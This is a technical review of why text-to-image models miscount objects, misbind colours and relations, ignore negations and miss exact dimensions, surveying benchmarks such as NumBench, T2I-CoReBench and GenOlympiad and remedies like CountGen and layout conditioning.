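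### Objects that merge

Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, proposed a simple mathematical model of how crowding reduces a count. In their model, a picture has $M$ regions, each with room for one separately visible object, and each of the $n$ requested objects lands in a region at random. Two objects in the same region merge and look like one.

Any given region stays empty with probability $(1-1/M)^n$, so the expected number of visible objects is $M[1-(1-1/M)^n]$, and the expected loss is

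$$n - M\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^n\right] \approx \frac{n(n-1)}{2M}$$

The approximation has an intuitive reading. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of objects, and each pair collides with probability $1/M$. It works when $n$ is small compared with $M$, and overstates the loss when the picture is crowded. With $M=100$, a value chosen only for illustration, the figures are:

| Objects requested | Expected loss, exact | Expected loss, approximate | Chance that no objects merge |
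|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 63% |
| 25 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 50 | 10.5 | 12.3 | about 1 in 3 million |

The loss is about 24 times as large for 50 objects as for 10. A model that places objects independently could therefore look competent at small numbers and incompetent at large ones, even though it works the same way in both cases.

Fewer objects are lost if the model coordinates where it puts them. Suppose each object goes to an unused region with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise lands at random. The approximate loss is then multiplied by $1-\lambda$. For 50 objects, the exact expected loss falls from 10.5 at $\lambda=0$ to 5.7 at $\lambda=0.5$ and zero at $\lambda=1$. On this account, regular arrangements such as grids should help. Jeong and colleagues saw something like this in their sphere experiment, where confining each sphere to its own sector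 of the scene substantially raised counting accuracy at every training set size.

Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that collisions cannot explain overcounting, because merging only removes objects. Collisions also cannot explain why a model draws the wrong kind of object or prefers certain scene sizes. The models tested on GeckoNum mostly drew too many objects, so collisions are unlikely to be the main cause of errors at small numbers. For the pump, the mathematical model predicts three bolts occasionally but never five.

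There is also some direct evidence that space isn't the main constraint. Yue and Vance added "seen from far away" to the prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which cut the area of each object by about half and left more room. By an automatic count, the median number of objects drawn rose from 8 to 10 when the prompt requested 12, and from 4.5 to 9 when it requested 30. But the number drawn still hardly depended on the number requested, and only about 2% of pictures had exactly the right number, the same as before.

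### How far counts fall in NumBench

NumBench is also the largest counting benchmark so far. Its 640,000 prompts cover 1,600 kinds of object and use every number from 1 to 100 equally often. Half of the prompts name one kind of object and half name two. Each basic prompt appears once with no layout instruction and again with one of three instructions (grid, scene or random). Each of these versions also has a copy that asks for defects such as blurred, cropped or overlapping objects.

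Wadhwa and colleagues tested nine systems. Five are commercial: Midjourney, Grok, Sora, Gemini and OpenAI's image generator. SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev] are open models, while CountGen and Bounded Attention are methods designed to control the number or placement of objects. The team ran the four non-commercial systems on all the prompts and the commercial ones on a balanced set of 3,200, with four pictures per prompt.

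For scoring, three object detectors look at each picture. Each detector gives every object it finds a confidence between 0 and 1, and a program adds up the confidences above a threshold and averages the totals to get an estimated count $\hat n$. For one kind of object the score is

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|\hat n-n|}{n}\right)$$

An estimate of 15 for a request of 20 scores 0.75, and so does an estimate of five bolts for a request of four. The score therefore measures how close the count is, and it can be high for a model that is almost never exact. The scores for prompts with one kind of object were:

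| System | 1–25 | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Bounded Attention | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| CountGen | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

On the smaller set of prompts, no commercial system scored as high as 0.75 for 1 to 25 objects or above 0.16 for 76 to 100. Scores were generally lower for prompts with two kinds of object, though Bounded Attention did slightly better on them for up to 25 objects.

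Among the three layout instructions, grids scored 0.45 on average, scenes 0.31 and random arrangements 0.32. This fits the collision model's prediction, but Wadhwa and colleagues point out that grids may also produce larger objects and plainer backgrounds, which are easier for detectors. The comparison also excludes prompts without a layout instruction, so it doesn't show how much adding a grid instruction helps.

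Training pictures may be another reason. Among the captioned pictures that Paiss and colleagues collected, those with high counts were more often flat, simple collections of objects than real scenes, so models may have had more training on neat rows. When asked for 12 to 30 objects, Qwen-Image drew complete grids in 34% of its pictures, and 37% of those grids had the right number, compared with 13% of its other pictures. Asking for a grid isn't always enough, though. When Yue and Vance prompted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for twelve objects "arranged in three rows of four", and for other numbers in the same way, at most 7% of the pictures had the right number.

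NumBench's absolute scores are hard to interpret. Half of the prompts ask for defects such as merged or cropped objects, which makes a wrong count more likely. The scores for requests above 50 objects are also much less reliable. In one study, three people counted the objects in each of 14,400 pictures. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.82 for requests up to 25, 0.58 for 26 to 50 and only 0.33 for 76 to 100. The correlation between detectors' counts and people's counts was above 0.8 up to 50 objects and about 0.4 in the top range. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore treat everything above 50 as a stress test.

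Even below 50, some of the decline probably comes from the detectors. Yue and Vance found that automatic counters miss many objects in dense crowds. In pictures from FLUX.2 [klein], Grounding DINO, one of the three detectors that NumBench uses, found fewer objects when the prompt asked for 25 than when it asked for 12, although people saw more. On one set of clean test grids with known numbers of objects, Grounding DINO counted 85% of the grids of 12 correctly, but only 40% of the grids of 30. A high correlation with people's counts doesn't rule out this kind of error, because a detector that always misses a third of the objects still correlates perfectly. Li and colleagues showed that the choice of automatic counter can even change the ranking of image models.

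A score based on closeness can also reward a model that ignores the requested number. Yue and Vance calculated that a model that always drew 16 objects would be off by 27% on average for requests from 12 to 30, while a model that followed the request only roughly could be off by 38%. To tell these models apart, they recommend checking whether a larger request produces more objects from the same starting noise.

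These tests are weak evidence about the leading closed models of late 2026. The OpenAI pictures in NumBench date from January and February 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3, and Yue and Vance tested only open models. Neither study tested OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 or its successors, and NumBench's "Gemini" results are not specific to Nano Banana Pro. Qwen-Image's results at small numbers are a good reason not to assume that current models still fail to draw four bolts. It is still unclear whether they can draw exactly 30 of something.

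### Correcting the count during generation

Binyamin, Tewel and colleagues (2024), in *Make It Count*, developed CountGen, which corrects the number while SDXL is still working on the picture. It does so in several steps:

1. SDXL denoises the latent until about halfway through the noise schedule, when the layout is already visible in its internal features.
2. CountGen uses the attention weights for the object's word to find the cells that belong to objects. It then groups those cells with features from one layer of the network in which, for example, two neighbouring cats look different from each other. The number of groups is the count.
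3. If there are too many objects, it deletes the smallest ones from the layout. If there are too few, a separate network adds one at a time in a plausible place, such as a sixth kitten at the end of a row of five.
4. SDXL generates the picture again under the corrected layout. An optimization step pushes the attention for the object's word into the planned shapes, and a mask keeps the background from picking up features of the objects.

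The network that adds objects learned from about 10,000 pairs of layouts. Binyamin and colleagues made the pairs with SDXL, using the same seed and prompts that differed by one object, which usually gives two similar pictures. In human evaluation with requests of up to ten objects, CountGen raised the share of pictures with the right number of objects from SDXL's 26% to 54% on one set of prompts and from 29% to 48% on another. Qwen-Image reached 94% at four and six objects with no special method, which suggests that newer models have gained more from better training than SDXL did from CountGen, although the prompts were different.

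CountGen also outperforms SDXL at larger numbers in NumBench, but the gain is small in absolute terms. For 76 to 100 objects, CountGen scores 0.13 and SDXL scores 0.08. The small gain is unsurprising because the network that adds objects has room for only ten.

Other methods supply the whole arrangement from the start. Yue and Vance cut an object out of a picture made by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, pasted copies into a grid with the requested number, added noise, and let the model finish the picture from there. People counted the exact number in 59% of these pictures, compared with 4% when only the prompt gave the number. The arrangement also overrode the text. When the grid and the prompt gave different numbers, three models drew the prompt's number in at most 3.5% of pictures. With InstanceAssemble, a model that takes a box for each object as input, 68% of pictures were exact. Zhao and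 colleagues wrote the layout into the starting noise, which raised the share of exact pictures from 20% to 85% on their synthetic set of up to 50 objects, and from 75% to 86% on more natural scenes with two to six objects.

These results fit the evidence that models fail at large numbers when they turn the number word into a layout, since the same models draw many objects quite well once something else has set the positions. The pictures that Yue and Vance made from grids were of lower quality than ordinary ones, according to an automatic preference score. The methods also need access to the starting noise, the attention weights or a model that accepts boxes. A technical writer with an open model could use them to set the positions of four bolts, but ChatGPT and Gemini don't expose these controls.

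## Why do colours, features and relations end up on the wrong object?

A model can draw the right number of objects but give them the wrong features. For "a blue valve beside a green pipe", it may swap the colours, paint both parts blue, or draw a green pipe with a blue band. Attribute binding means giving each feature to the object the prompt assigns it to. Relations such as "above" and exclusions such as "no arrows" go wrong in related ways.

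Stable Diffusion can assign a colour to the wrong object before image generation starts, when the text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, or later, when attention passes those vectors to the wrong cells of the latent.

### Mixing in the text encoder

*TIE* (2026) notes that a token's vector in CLIP can contain information only from that token and earlier ones. In the valve prompt, the vector for "valve" can include "blue", as it should, but the vector for "pipe" can include "blue" and "valve" as well as "green". The vector for "blue" can't contain anything about which object is blue, because "valve" comes after it.

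CLIP adds an end marker after the last word and fills the remaining slots with padding. The end marker and padding come after all the words, so their vectors mix both colours with both objects, and the cells of the latent can draw on these vectors too. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026), which reviews earlier work on image models, lists the end marker's mixed vector among the proposed causes of leakage.

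CLIP's training does little to teach it which colour goes with which object, for the same reason that it gives numbers little weight. The words "blue", "valve", "green" and "pipe" in any order are usually enough to pick out the right caption for an image. Their order would matter only if the other captions included one with the colours swapped.

Many newer image models use a language model as their text encoder. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) tested the same remedies on Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP, and on Sana, which uses Google's language model Gemma. Rewriting the prompt to include placement instructions tended to help more on Sana, and for colours it helped about three times as much. Two remedies that adjust attention during generation tended to help more on Stable Diffusion. The paper's tentative explanation is that Gemma can represent which adjective belongs to which noun, while CLIP loses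 part of this information. The two image models also differ in other ways, so the encoder may not be the whole reason.

### Colours that reach the wrong cells

The second kind of leak can happen even with a good encoder. Suppose a cell in the middle of the area that will become the pipe puts 40% of its attention on "pipe", 25% on "green" and 20% on "blue". That cell receives nearly as much blue as green. Nothing ties the weight on "blue" to the weight on "valve", so the pipe may pick up blue wherever the attention maps for "blue" and "pipe" overlap.

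Cells also exchange information with each other, which can blend the features of objects that look alike. This could be a particular problem for technical drawings, which often show rows of similar parts.

*DifFRACT* (2026) traced a colour leak inside a model. The researchers split the model's activity into features, patterns that each correspond to something recognizable, such as "red", and measured how strongly these features affected each other. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the blue in the picture came mainly from blue features. A few red features from the text also contributed, but 10 to 100 times more weakly. When the researchers greatly amplified these red features, the cup turned red with three of five seeds. With the other two, the red features were missing from the trace, and amplifying them coloured the background instead. This fits the common experience that a prompt works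 with one seed and fails with the next. Because the researchers forced the leak, the experiment doesn't show how often leaks happen on their own.

Training also biases models towards the typical appearance of things. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tested image models as classifiers, which pick the caption that gives the lowest noise-estimation error for an existing picture. Some of their binding errors came from colours and objects that often occur together in training, and this part of the error reversed when the objects had untypical colours. They still made fewer binding errors than OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Classifying pictures is a different task from generating them, but similar biases appear in generation. *Easier Painting than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that failed to draw a car with square wheels even when the prompt explicitly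 specified them. The text encoder is an unlikely cause of that failure, since the instruction was plain.

### Relations between objects

"The sensor is above the filter, not touching it" is harder than a colour, because it describes two objects at once. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey published at the AAAI conference, express "on" as a condition on the boxes around two objects. The same approach works for the sensor $s$ and the filter $f$. If each box has its top-left corner at $(x, y)$, width $w$ and height $h$, with $y$ measured downward from the top of the picture, the sentence requires

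$$y_f-(y_s+h_s)>\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad [x_s,\,x_s+w_s]\cap[x_f,\,x_f+w_f]\neq\varnothing$$

The first condition requires the sensor's lower edge to be more than $\epsilon$ above the filter's upper edge. The second requires the sensor and filter to overlap horizontally.

A drawing program can check that the sensor is above the filter and not touching it by comparing their boxes, but a diffusion model has no boxes. The word "above" has to affect the layout through the same attention that carries the colours, and no patch of the picture corresponds to "above" in the way that a patch corresponds to "sensor". "The sensor is above the filter" and "the filter is above the sensor" also use the same words, so an encoder that represents word order poorly gives the generator almost the same input for both. *CCG Diffusion* cites earlier findings that CLIP's sentence vectors don't represent spatial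 relations correctly. "Not touching" can depend on a small gap, and in Stable Diffusion a gap of less than about eight pixels is narrower than one cell of the latent.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *DetailMaster* that models tend to put objects in the centre of the picture or in their usual real-world places, even when the prompt specifies another position. It is therefore harder to get a model to draw a sensor above a filter if the sensor normally sits below it.

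Diffusion models can learn simple relations, however. The small models that Jeong and colleagues trained without a text encoder did so reliably in scenes with two objects. This suggests much of the trouble in real models comes from the text encoder, the training data or the number of objects in the scene.

### Why "no arrows" can produce arrows

Captions usually describe what a picture contains, and hardly anyone captions a pump diagram "no arrows". Vatsa and colleagues collected estimates of how many captions contain an explicit negation such as "no" or "without":

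| Caption collection | Captions with explicit negation |
|---|---|
| MS COCO | about 0.4% |
| LAION-400M | about 0.6% |
| CC3M | 1.63% |
| CC12M | about 2.5% |

In such data, the word "arrows" appears mostly beside pictures with arrows, and few examples show what "no" should change. Including "arrows" in a prompt, even after "no", can therefore make a model trained on this data more likely to draw them. Because absence has no location, "no arrows" also has to apply to every cell, whereas "arrows" can attach to the patch where an arrow is forming.

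The survey also describes the opposite error. A model may attach "not" to the wrong phrase or remove too much, so that a diagram loses its label lines along with its arrows.

Most of this evidence concerns CLIP and similar models. Training them on captions with added negations, such as the 228,000 image-caption pairs in CC-Neg, improves their understanding of negation. Vatsa and colleagues report, however, that methods which change the model's structure, for example by marking regions that must stay empty, generally work better than contrastive retraining. A language-model encoder should represent the text "no arrows" much better than CLIP does, but the image generator still has to learn what the phrase means for a picture, and its training captions may contain few examples.

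OpenAI advises users to state what a picture must leave out, which suggests that it expects its current models to follow such instructions. But none of the four benchmarks discussed below scores exclusions separately, so it is unclear how reliably the newest models follow them.

### Combined requirements

The survey's main argument is about prompts that combine several kinds of requirement. If a count, a spatial relation and an exclusion succeeded or failed independently, their chances would multiply:

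$$F_{\text{ind}}=F_{\text{count}}\times F_{\text{spatial}}\times F_{\text{negation}},\qquad \rho=\frac{F}{F_{\text{ind}}}$$

where $F$ is the actual chance that the picture meets all three. A value of $\rho$ below 1 means that the requirements interfere with each other, for example because forcing the layout upsets the count. Vatsa and colleagues give an illustration in which each kind succeeds 70% of the time. Independence predicts 34.3%, and a $\rho$ of 0.58 cuts that to about 20%. They say that models consistently fall below the independent prediction, but the 0.58 is part of the illustration and they don't present it as a measurement.

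The human counts from GenEval 2 suggest less interference. Qwen-Image's share of fully correct pictures was about 0.94 times the share expected if errors were independent, so the compounding of independent errors explains nearly all of the drop. The gap was larger for the longest prompts, but those probably contained more of the difficult kinds of detail.

Even with no interference, a model that met each of the 15 requirements of the technical writer's pump diagram 95% of the time would get all of them right in only 46% of its pictures, because the probabilities multiply.

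### Long prompts

People who need exact pictures tend to write long prompts, and Jiao and colleagues built DetailMaster to test them. They started from detailed human captions of real photographs, had models add features, positions and relationships, and ended up with 4,116 prompts averaging 285 tokens. A judge model then checked the pictures from 19 image models. Some of the results, in percent correct, were:

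| Model | Object features | Positions | Relationships | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.8 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 22.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 51.5 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 95.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 51.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 98.4 |
| GPT Image-1 | 59.4 | 53.9 | 63.1 | 97.5 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is at a disadvantage because it accepts only 77 tokens, about a quarter of an average prompt. The other three models accept far more text and get the general scene right almost every time, but they do much worse on features, positions and relationships.

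The scores depend heavily on the judge. When Jiao and colleagues replaced their usual judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with InternVL3-9B, Qwen-Image's score rose from 60.0% to 86.6% for relationships and from 47.0% to 77.5% for positions. They consider the second judge too lenient. The ranking of the models stayed almost the same, so the table is better evidence of which models are ahead than of how often they are right.

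To separate the effect of reading more text from the effect of training on longer text, Jiao and colleagues trained four versions of a modified SDXL:

| Token limit | Training prompts | Object features correct | Relationships correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | short | 24.4% | 8.4% |
| 512 | short | 25.4% | 10.1% |
| 77 | long | 27.4% | 10.7% |
| 512 | long | 30.5% | 13.1% |

Training on long prompts helped more than raising the limit, and doing both helped most. But even the best version got only about one relationship in eight right, so longer prompts alone were not enough for the old SDXL design.

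Accuracy also fell steadily as prompts grew from under 250 tokens to over 400, in all ten models that Jiao and colleagues compared on prompt length. This is partly because models leave objects out, but the features of the objects that did appear were also less accurate, which points to leakage. Longer prompts usually contain more requirements as well as more words, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Adding decorative detail to the pump prompt is risky either way. Jiao and colleagues also tested Google's Nano Banana 2, released in 2026, and concluded that leakage and strong visual habits are still a challenge.

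### How newer models do on dense prompts

*Easier Painting than Thinking*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, introduced T2I-CoReBench, which covers more models, 38 in all. The benchmark has 1,080 prompts, 90 for each of 12 skills, and 13,536 yes/no questions. Four skills test what the prompt states outright: many objects, many attributes, many relations and several pieces of text. The other eight test what a model has to infer, such as the outcome of an action. Three language models wrote the prompts and questions, people checked them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the pictures. The score is the average share of questions that a picture passes, so it is a form of item accuracy.

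| Model | Parameters in the image generator | Many attributes | Many relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2 billion | 60.6 | 33.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8 billion | 60.0 | 32.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 60.3 | 44.1 |
| FLUX.2-klein-4B | 4 billion | 77.1 | 63.5 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 80 billion | 81.2 | 63.7 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 32 billion | 83.4 | 72.7 |
| Nano Banana Pro | undisclosed | 85.5 | 83.4 |

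The attribute prompts attach about 20 features to a single subject, so they show whether a model drops details but are a weak test of whether a colour leaks from one object to another. The relation prompts are closer to a labelled diagram, with about 15 relations in one scene. At 83.4% accuracy per relation, a whole scene would be right about 7% of the time if errors were independent. Real errors tend to cluster, which would raise that figure, and some of the recorded errors are probably the judge's.

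Scores on this benchmark also vary with the test set-up. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reran Qwen-Image under its own matched conditions, with the same judge. The model scored 91.0 on attributes and 80.0 on relations, up from 79.6 and 65.6 in the original results. Changing how the model received its text raised these scores to 95.5 and 87.7. This is further evidence that how an image model receives its text still limits binding and relations, even with a modern encoder.

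SANEval tests the skills separately. Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *SANEval*, used about 5,000 simple prompts built from templates and 250 harder ones that people wrote. A detector that isn't limited to fixed classes finds each object, and a program cuts it out of the picture. A judge model then answers a question such as "What color is the dress?" without being told the expected colour. Six models from Google, ByteDance and OpenAI, all from 2025 or earlier, had these ranges of scores, where 1 is perfect:

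| Skill | Simple prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.55–0.63 | 0.31–0.57 |
| Texture | 0.43–0.50 | 0.34–0.48 |
| Shape | 0.25–0.35 | 0.17–0.32 |
| Spatial relation | 0.34–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Count | 0.52–0.61 | 0.31–0.43 |

All six models had lower averages on the hard prompts, and GPT Image 1 fell the furthest, from 0.48 to 0.29. But SANEval's scores are only weakly related to human judgement. On 500 pictures that four people rated, the correlation was 0.22, and it fell to 0.10 when Pramanik and colleagues used unrounded averages of the human ratings. At 0.10, the scores account for about 1% of the variation in the ratings. CompBench++ and GenEval, two older benchmarks tested on the same pictures, had correlations slightly below zero. SANEval also gives an object zero for colour if the detector can't find it, so a low colour score may mean a missing object. It determines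 spatial relations from the centres of the objects, so a sensor resting on the filter would count as "above" it.

Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (August 2026) tested newer systems on longer descriptions in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*. They had a language model rate the difficulty of about 7,000 descriptions of real photographs and kept the 48 hardest. Four systems each made one picture per description. GPT-5.4-Pro wrote a weighted checklist for every picture, and Gemini 3.1 Pro applied it. Each picture's score is the points it earns, minus penalties for errors such as extra objects or garbled text, as a percentage of the points available.

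| System | Score | Requirements missed per picture | Other errors per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) | 84.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| FLUX.2 | 82.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 65.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 63.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The judge gave each failure a code, and the code for a feature on the wrong object was not among the most common for any of the four systems. The leaders' missed requirements were mostly miscounts, plus spatial errors for Gemini and missing elements for FLUX.2. Binding errors did occur, for example on a prompt for a street scene with three buildings, each with its own wall colour, lantern and balcony. Hunyuan gave one building the wrong colours for its wall and window frames, and scored 25.5.

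This result is encouraging for binding, but the test was small. No person checked the verdicts, and the judge comes from the same family as the winning system. The prompts also describe real photographs, so a model's learned associations would often have helped. The 2.5-point lead means little with one picture per prompt, especially as scores varied widely between prompts. Gemini scored 100 for a car-shaped mailbox and 43.8 for a swimming competition.

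### Does the architecture have a "fundamental flaw"?

Vatsa and colleagues conclude that a fundamental flaw in the architecture of today's leading models leaves them unable to handle logical composition. They give three causes. Captions almost never contain negations, attention uses continuous weights and is unsuited to discrete logic, and benchmarks reward plausible pictures. They argue that scaling alone won't close the gap. They show pictures from GPT-Image-1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-Imagine that fail prompts such as an assembly line with five robotic arms, none of them red, three on one side and two on the other.

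The first cause is well documented, but it lies in the data, which developers can change. The argument about attention is weaker, because language models use the same operation with the same continuous weights and routinely handle "not" and "exactly three" in text. The survey also points out that satisfying arbitrary sets of spatial constraints is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. This has little bearing on a pump with 15 requirements, which a person can lay out in minutes.

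The T2I-CoReBench results are also evidence against a fixed limit. The score for relations rose from 44.1 with FLUX.1-dev to 72.7 with FLUX.2-dev, and both are diffusion models that rely on attention. Nano Banana Pro reached 83.4, although Google discloses too little to show whether it uses the same kind of architecture. Newer models have continued to improve. *Beyond Basic Generation*, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, ranks GPT Image 2 about five points ahead of the next model on complex prompts and the lab's own Qwen Image 2.0 Pro fifth.

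The survey's claim about scaling is better supported. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has four times as many parameters as the Medium version but scored no better on relations. FLUX.2-klein-4B matched HunyuanImage-3.0, which is 20 times its size. Li and colleagues credit much of the recent progress to stronger text encoders, and the DetailMaster experiment suggests that training on detailed prompts helps.

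Abdoli and colleagues make a more modest version of the architectural argument, that none of these systems explicitly represents a constraint such as "exactly four objects". Better training makes a picture more likely to meet such a constraint but doesn't guarantee it. If errors were independent, a model that got 99% of requirements right would still get about one pump diagram in seven wrong.

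## Can a model place things at exact positions and dimensions?

Image models are much better at rough arrangements than at exact ones. "The inlet sits on the left" is a rough instruction because many positions satisfy it. "A circle 60 units across, centred in a panel 300 units by 200" is a metric instruction because it allows only one size and position, within a small tolerance. A random point in that panel has a one in four chance of falling in the top left quarter, but only about a one in 2,100 chance of falling within three units of the centre.

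### A panel with no dimensions shown

Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, give a metric prompt that makes a good worked example. It describes a flat mechanical panel seen from the front, in thin black lines on white, without shading, text or dimensions. The panel contains ten shapes:

| Part | Size (units) | Centre (units) | Proportion to check | Size if the panel is 1,200 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
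| Panel outline | 300 × 200 | (150, 100) | width is 1.5 times height | 1,200 × 800 |
| Outer circle | 60 across | (150, 100) | 20% of panel width | 240 |
| Inner circle | 30 across | (150, 100) | half the outer circle | 120 |
| Four holes | 16 across | 60 or 240 across, 50 or 150 up | 5.3% of panel width | 64 |
| Horizontal slot, round ends | 120 × 12 | (150, 50) | 40% of panel width | 480 × 48 |
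| Two vertical slots | 12 × 70 | (110, 100) and (190, 100) | 35% of panel height | 48 × 280 |
| Square cutout | 24 × 24 | (150, 150) | 8% of panel width | 96 × 96 |

The units are arbitrary, so a reader can check only the proportions. Any image editor that shows the pointer's coordinates is enough:

1. Measure the width and height of the panel outline. The width divided by the height should be 1.5.
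2. Divide the width by 300 to get the number of pixels per unit.
3. For each part, note the left, right, top and bottom edges, measured from the corner of the panel. The difference between opposite edges gives the size, and their average gives the centre.
4. Convert both to units and compare them with the prompt.

Suppose the panel is 1,200 pixels wide, so that a unit is four pixels, and the outer circle runs from 492 to 732 pixels. The circle has the correct width of 240 pixels, but its centre is at 612 pixels, or 153 units, which is three units too far to the right. Few people would notice this error, 1% of the panel's width, by looking at the circle alone. But it shrinks the gap between the circle and the right-hand slot from four units to one, and an error of 2% would make the circle overlap the slot.

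The prompt itself is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify the origin of the coordinates or whether the second number increases upwards, as in most engineering work, or downwards, as in most image software. The square cutout could therefore be above or below the circles, and two mirror-image drawings fit the wording. Specifying the origin and the direction would remove the ambiguity.

Ordinary engineering drawings include written dimensions, and a machinist normally works from those numbers instead of measuring the lines. The panel has none, so all the information has to come from its lines.

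### Why the generator has no ruler

A drawing program given the dimensions "60" and "300" multiplies both by the same scale and draws the result. In a diffusion model like Stable Diffusion, the two numbers affect the latent only through the prompt's vectors. No step divides 60 by 300 or marks a cell of the latent as 150 units from an edge.

Training does little to teach the network exact positions and dimensions. A caption that mentions a 60 mm flange can accompany a photograph taken from any distance, so the number is almost no guide to the flange's size in pixels. A misplaced hole also adds as little to the training loss as an extra bolt. If the panel's lines are one unit thick, drawing one of the four holes in a completely wrong place changes less than 0.2% of the panel's area.

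Resolution is another difficulty. In a 512-pixel picture from Stable Diffusion, a panel 480 pixels wide has 1.6 pixels per unit, so the four-unit gap beside the circle is about six pixels wide, less than one cell of the latent.

An image generator built on a language model has an advantage because it can work out that the circle should take up a fifth of the width. But calculating the right proportion doesn't guarantee that it will draw the circle's edge in the right place. These arguments are based on how the systems work, not on experimental results.

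### How the best models did on GenOlympiad

Hu and colleagues looked for prompts that the best models fail. They wrote the first examples by hand, including the panel, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used them to brainstorm about 1,600 more tasks. The team removed weak or repetitive ideas and tested the rest on five image models (GPT-Image-2, GPT-Image-1.5, Nano Banana 2, FLUX.2 pro and Seedream 4.5). They kept the 801 tasks on which fewer than three models got full marks and the average score was below 35 out of 100, or below 60 if at least one model scored zero.

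Each task has its own checking program. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first answers some easy yes/no questions, and an image that fails any of them scores zero. For most of the hard questions, the judge then marks evidence on the image, such as a box around each object or a line along a compass needle. A script calculates the answer from the coordinates of the marks. If the judge can't mark the image properly, the program leaves that task out of the image model's score.

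On 117 hard questions that needed the marks, the judge's verdicts matched those of human annotators 91.5% of the time when it used them, compared with 68.4% when it only looked at the picture and answered.

The strict score is the share of scored tasks in which a picture passes everything, so it is a form of all-correct rate. The relaxed score gives partial credit. The benchmark covers more than 20 systems, including these:

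| System | All tasks, strict | All tasks, relaxed | Quantity and precision, strict | Spatial and 3D reasoning, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing drawing code | 40.5 | 56.1 | 40.8 | 26.7 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 | 17.1 | 11.2 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 14.9 | 29.6 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 25.4 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
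| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 5.2 | 10.1 |
| FLUX.2 dev (open) | 3.5 | 10.3 | 1.4 | 5.6 |

The task group closest to the panel is "quantity and precision", which covers exact ratios, angles and instrument readings, but also large counts. No image model passed more than about one in six of these tasks, while GPT-6 Astra, a language model that wrote code to draw the pictures, passed two in five.

These are not general success rates, because the team kept only tasks that image models tended to fail. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this filter may have lowered the scores of the five models used for filtering. This affects the ranking, because the three highest-scoring image models were not among those five. The results appear stable, since a second run of GPT-Image-2.5 had a strict score of 14.2, compared with 14.9 in the first. OpenAI's Images 2.6 and Google's Nano Banana 3 came out too late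 to be tested.

Hu and colleagues say that frontier models fail the hand-written examples, but they record no individual result for the panel. Their only explanation is the example's heading, which labels it a test of exact geometry. In their trials, a task was easy if its final picture could be described in words, because a language model could then work out the answer and rewrite the prompt as a simple description. By that rule the panel should be easy, since its prompt already fully describes the finished drawing. If models still fail it, the problem must be in the drawing.

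An experiment with rewritten prompts is consistent with this. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the overall strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. The score rose from 6.5 to 55.8 on tasks with a hidden calculation, but only from 13.2 to 24.3 on quantity and precision, and it fell from 18.4 to 12.5 on spatial and 3D reasoning.

The same models can handle rough arrangements well, as the rejected examples show. Hu and colleagues discarded one task as too easy after recording GPT-Image-2 as correct on it. The task was a still life with eight relations, such as a green ball above a yellow box and an orange bottle behind a blue book. They seem to have judged the image informally, though, because the prompt asks for exactly eight objects and then names ten. Their recorded failures include an image of a vernier caliper, a sliding measuring tool with a fine scale, that was supposed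 to read 23.64 but didn't.

### Giving the model a layout as well as words

In another approach, called layout conditioning, the user supplies boxes, a sketch or an edge map (a picture that contains only outlines) along with the prompt to show where things should go. Later open models followed the pattern of two methods from 2023, GLIGEN and ControlNet.

GLIGEN takes a box and a short phrase for each object. Aggarwal, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *OverLay++*, describe it as adding gated self-attention layers to an already trained Stable Diffusion model. It turns each phrase and the coordinates of its box into one extra token, and the new layers let the cells of the latent draw on these tokens. In simplified form, with $v$ for the cells' features and $g$ for the box tokens, each layer computes

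$$v \leftarrow v + \tanh(\gamma)\,\text{SelfAttn}([v, g])$$

and keeps only the part of the output that belongs to the cells. The gate $\gamma$ starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before. Training then adjusts $\gamma$ and the new layers while the original weights stay fixed. If the panel filled the whole picture, the box for its outer circle would run from 0.40 to 0.60 across and from 0.35 to 0.65 down. The user has then done the division that the model can't be trusted to do.

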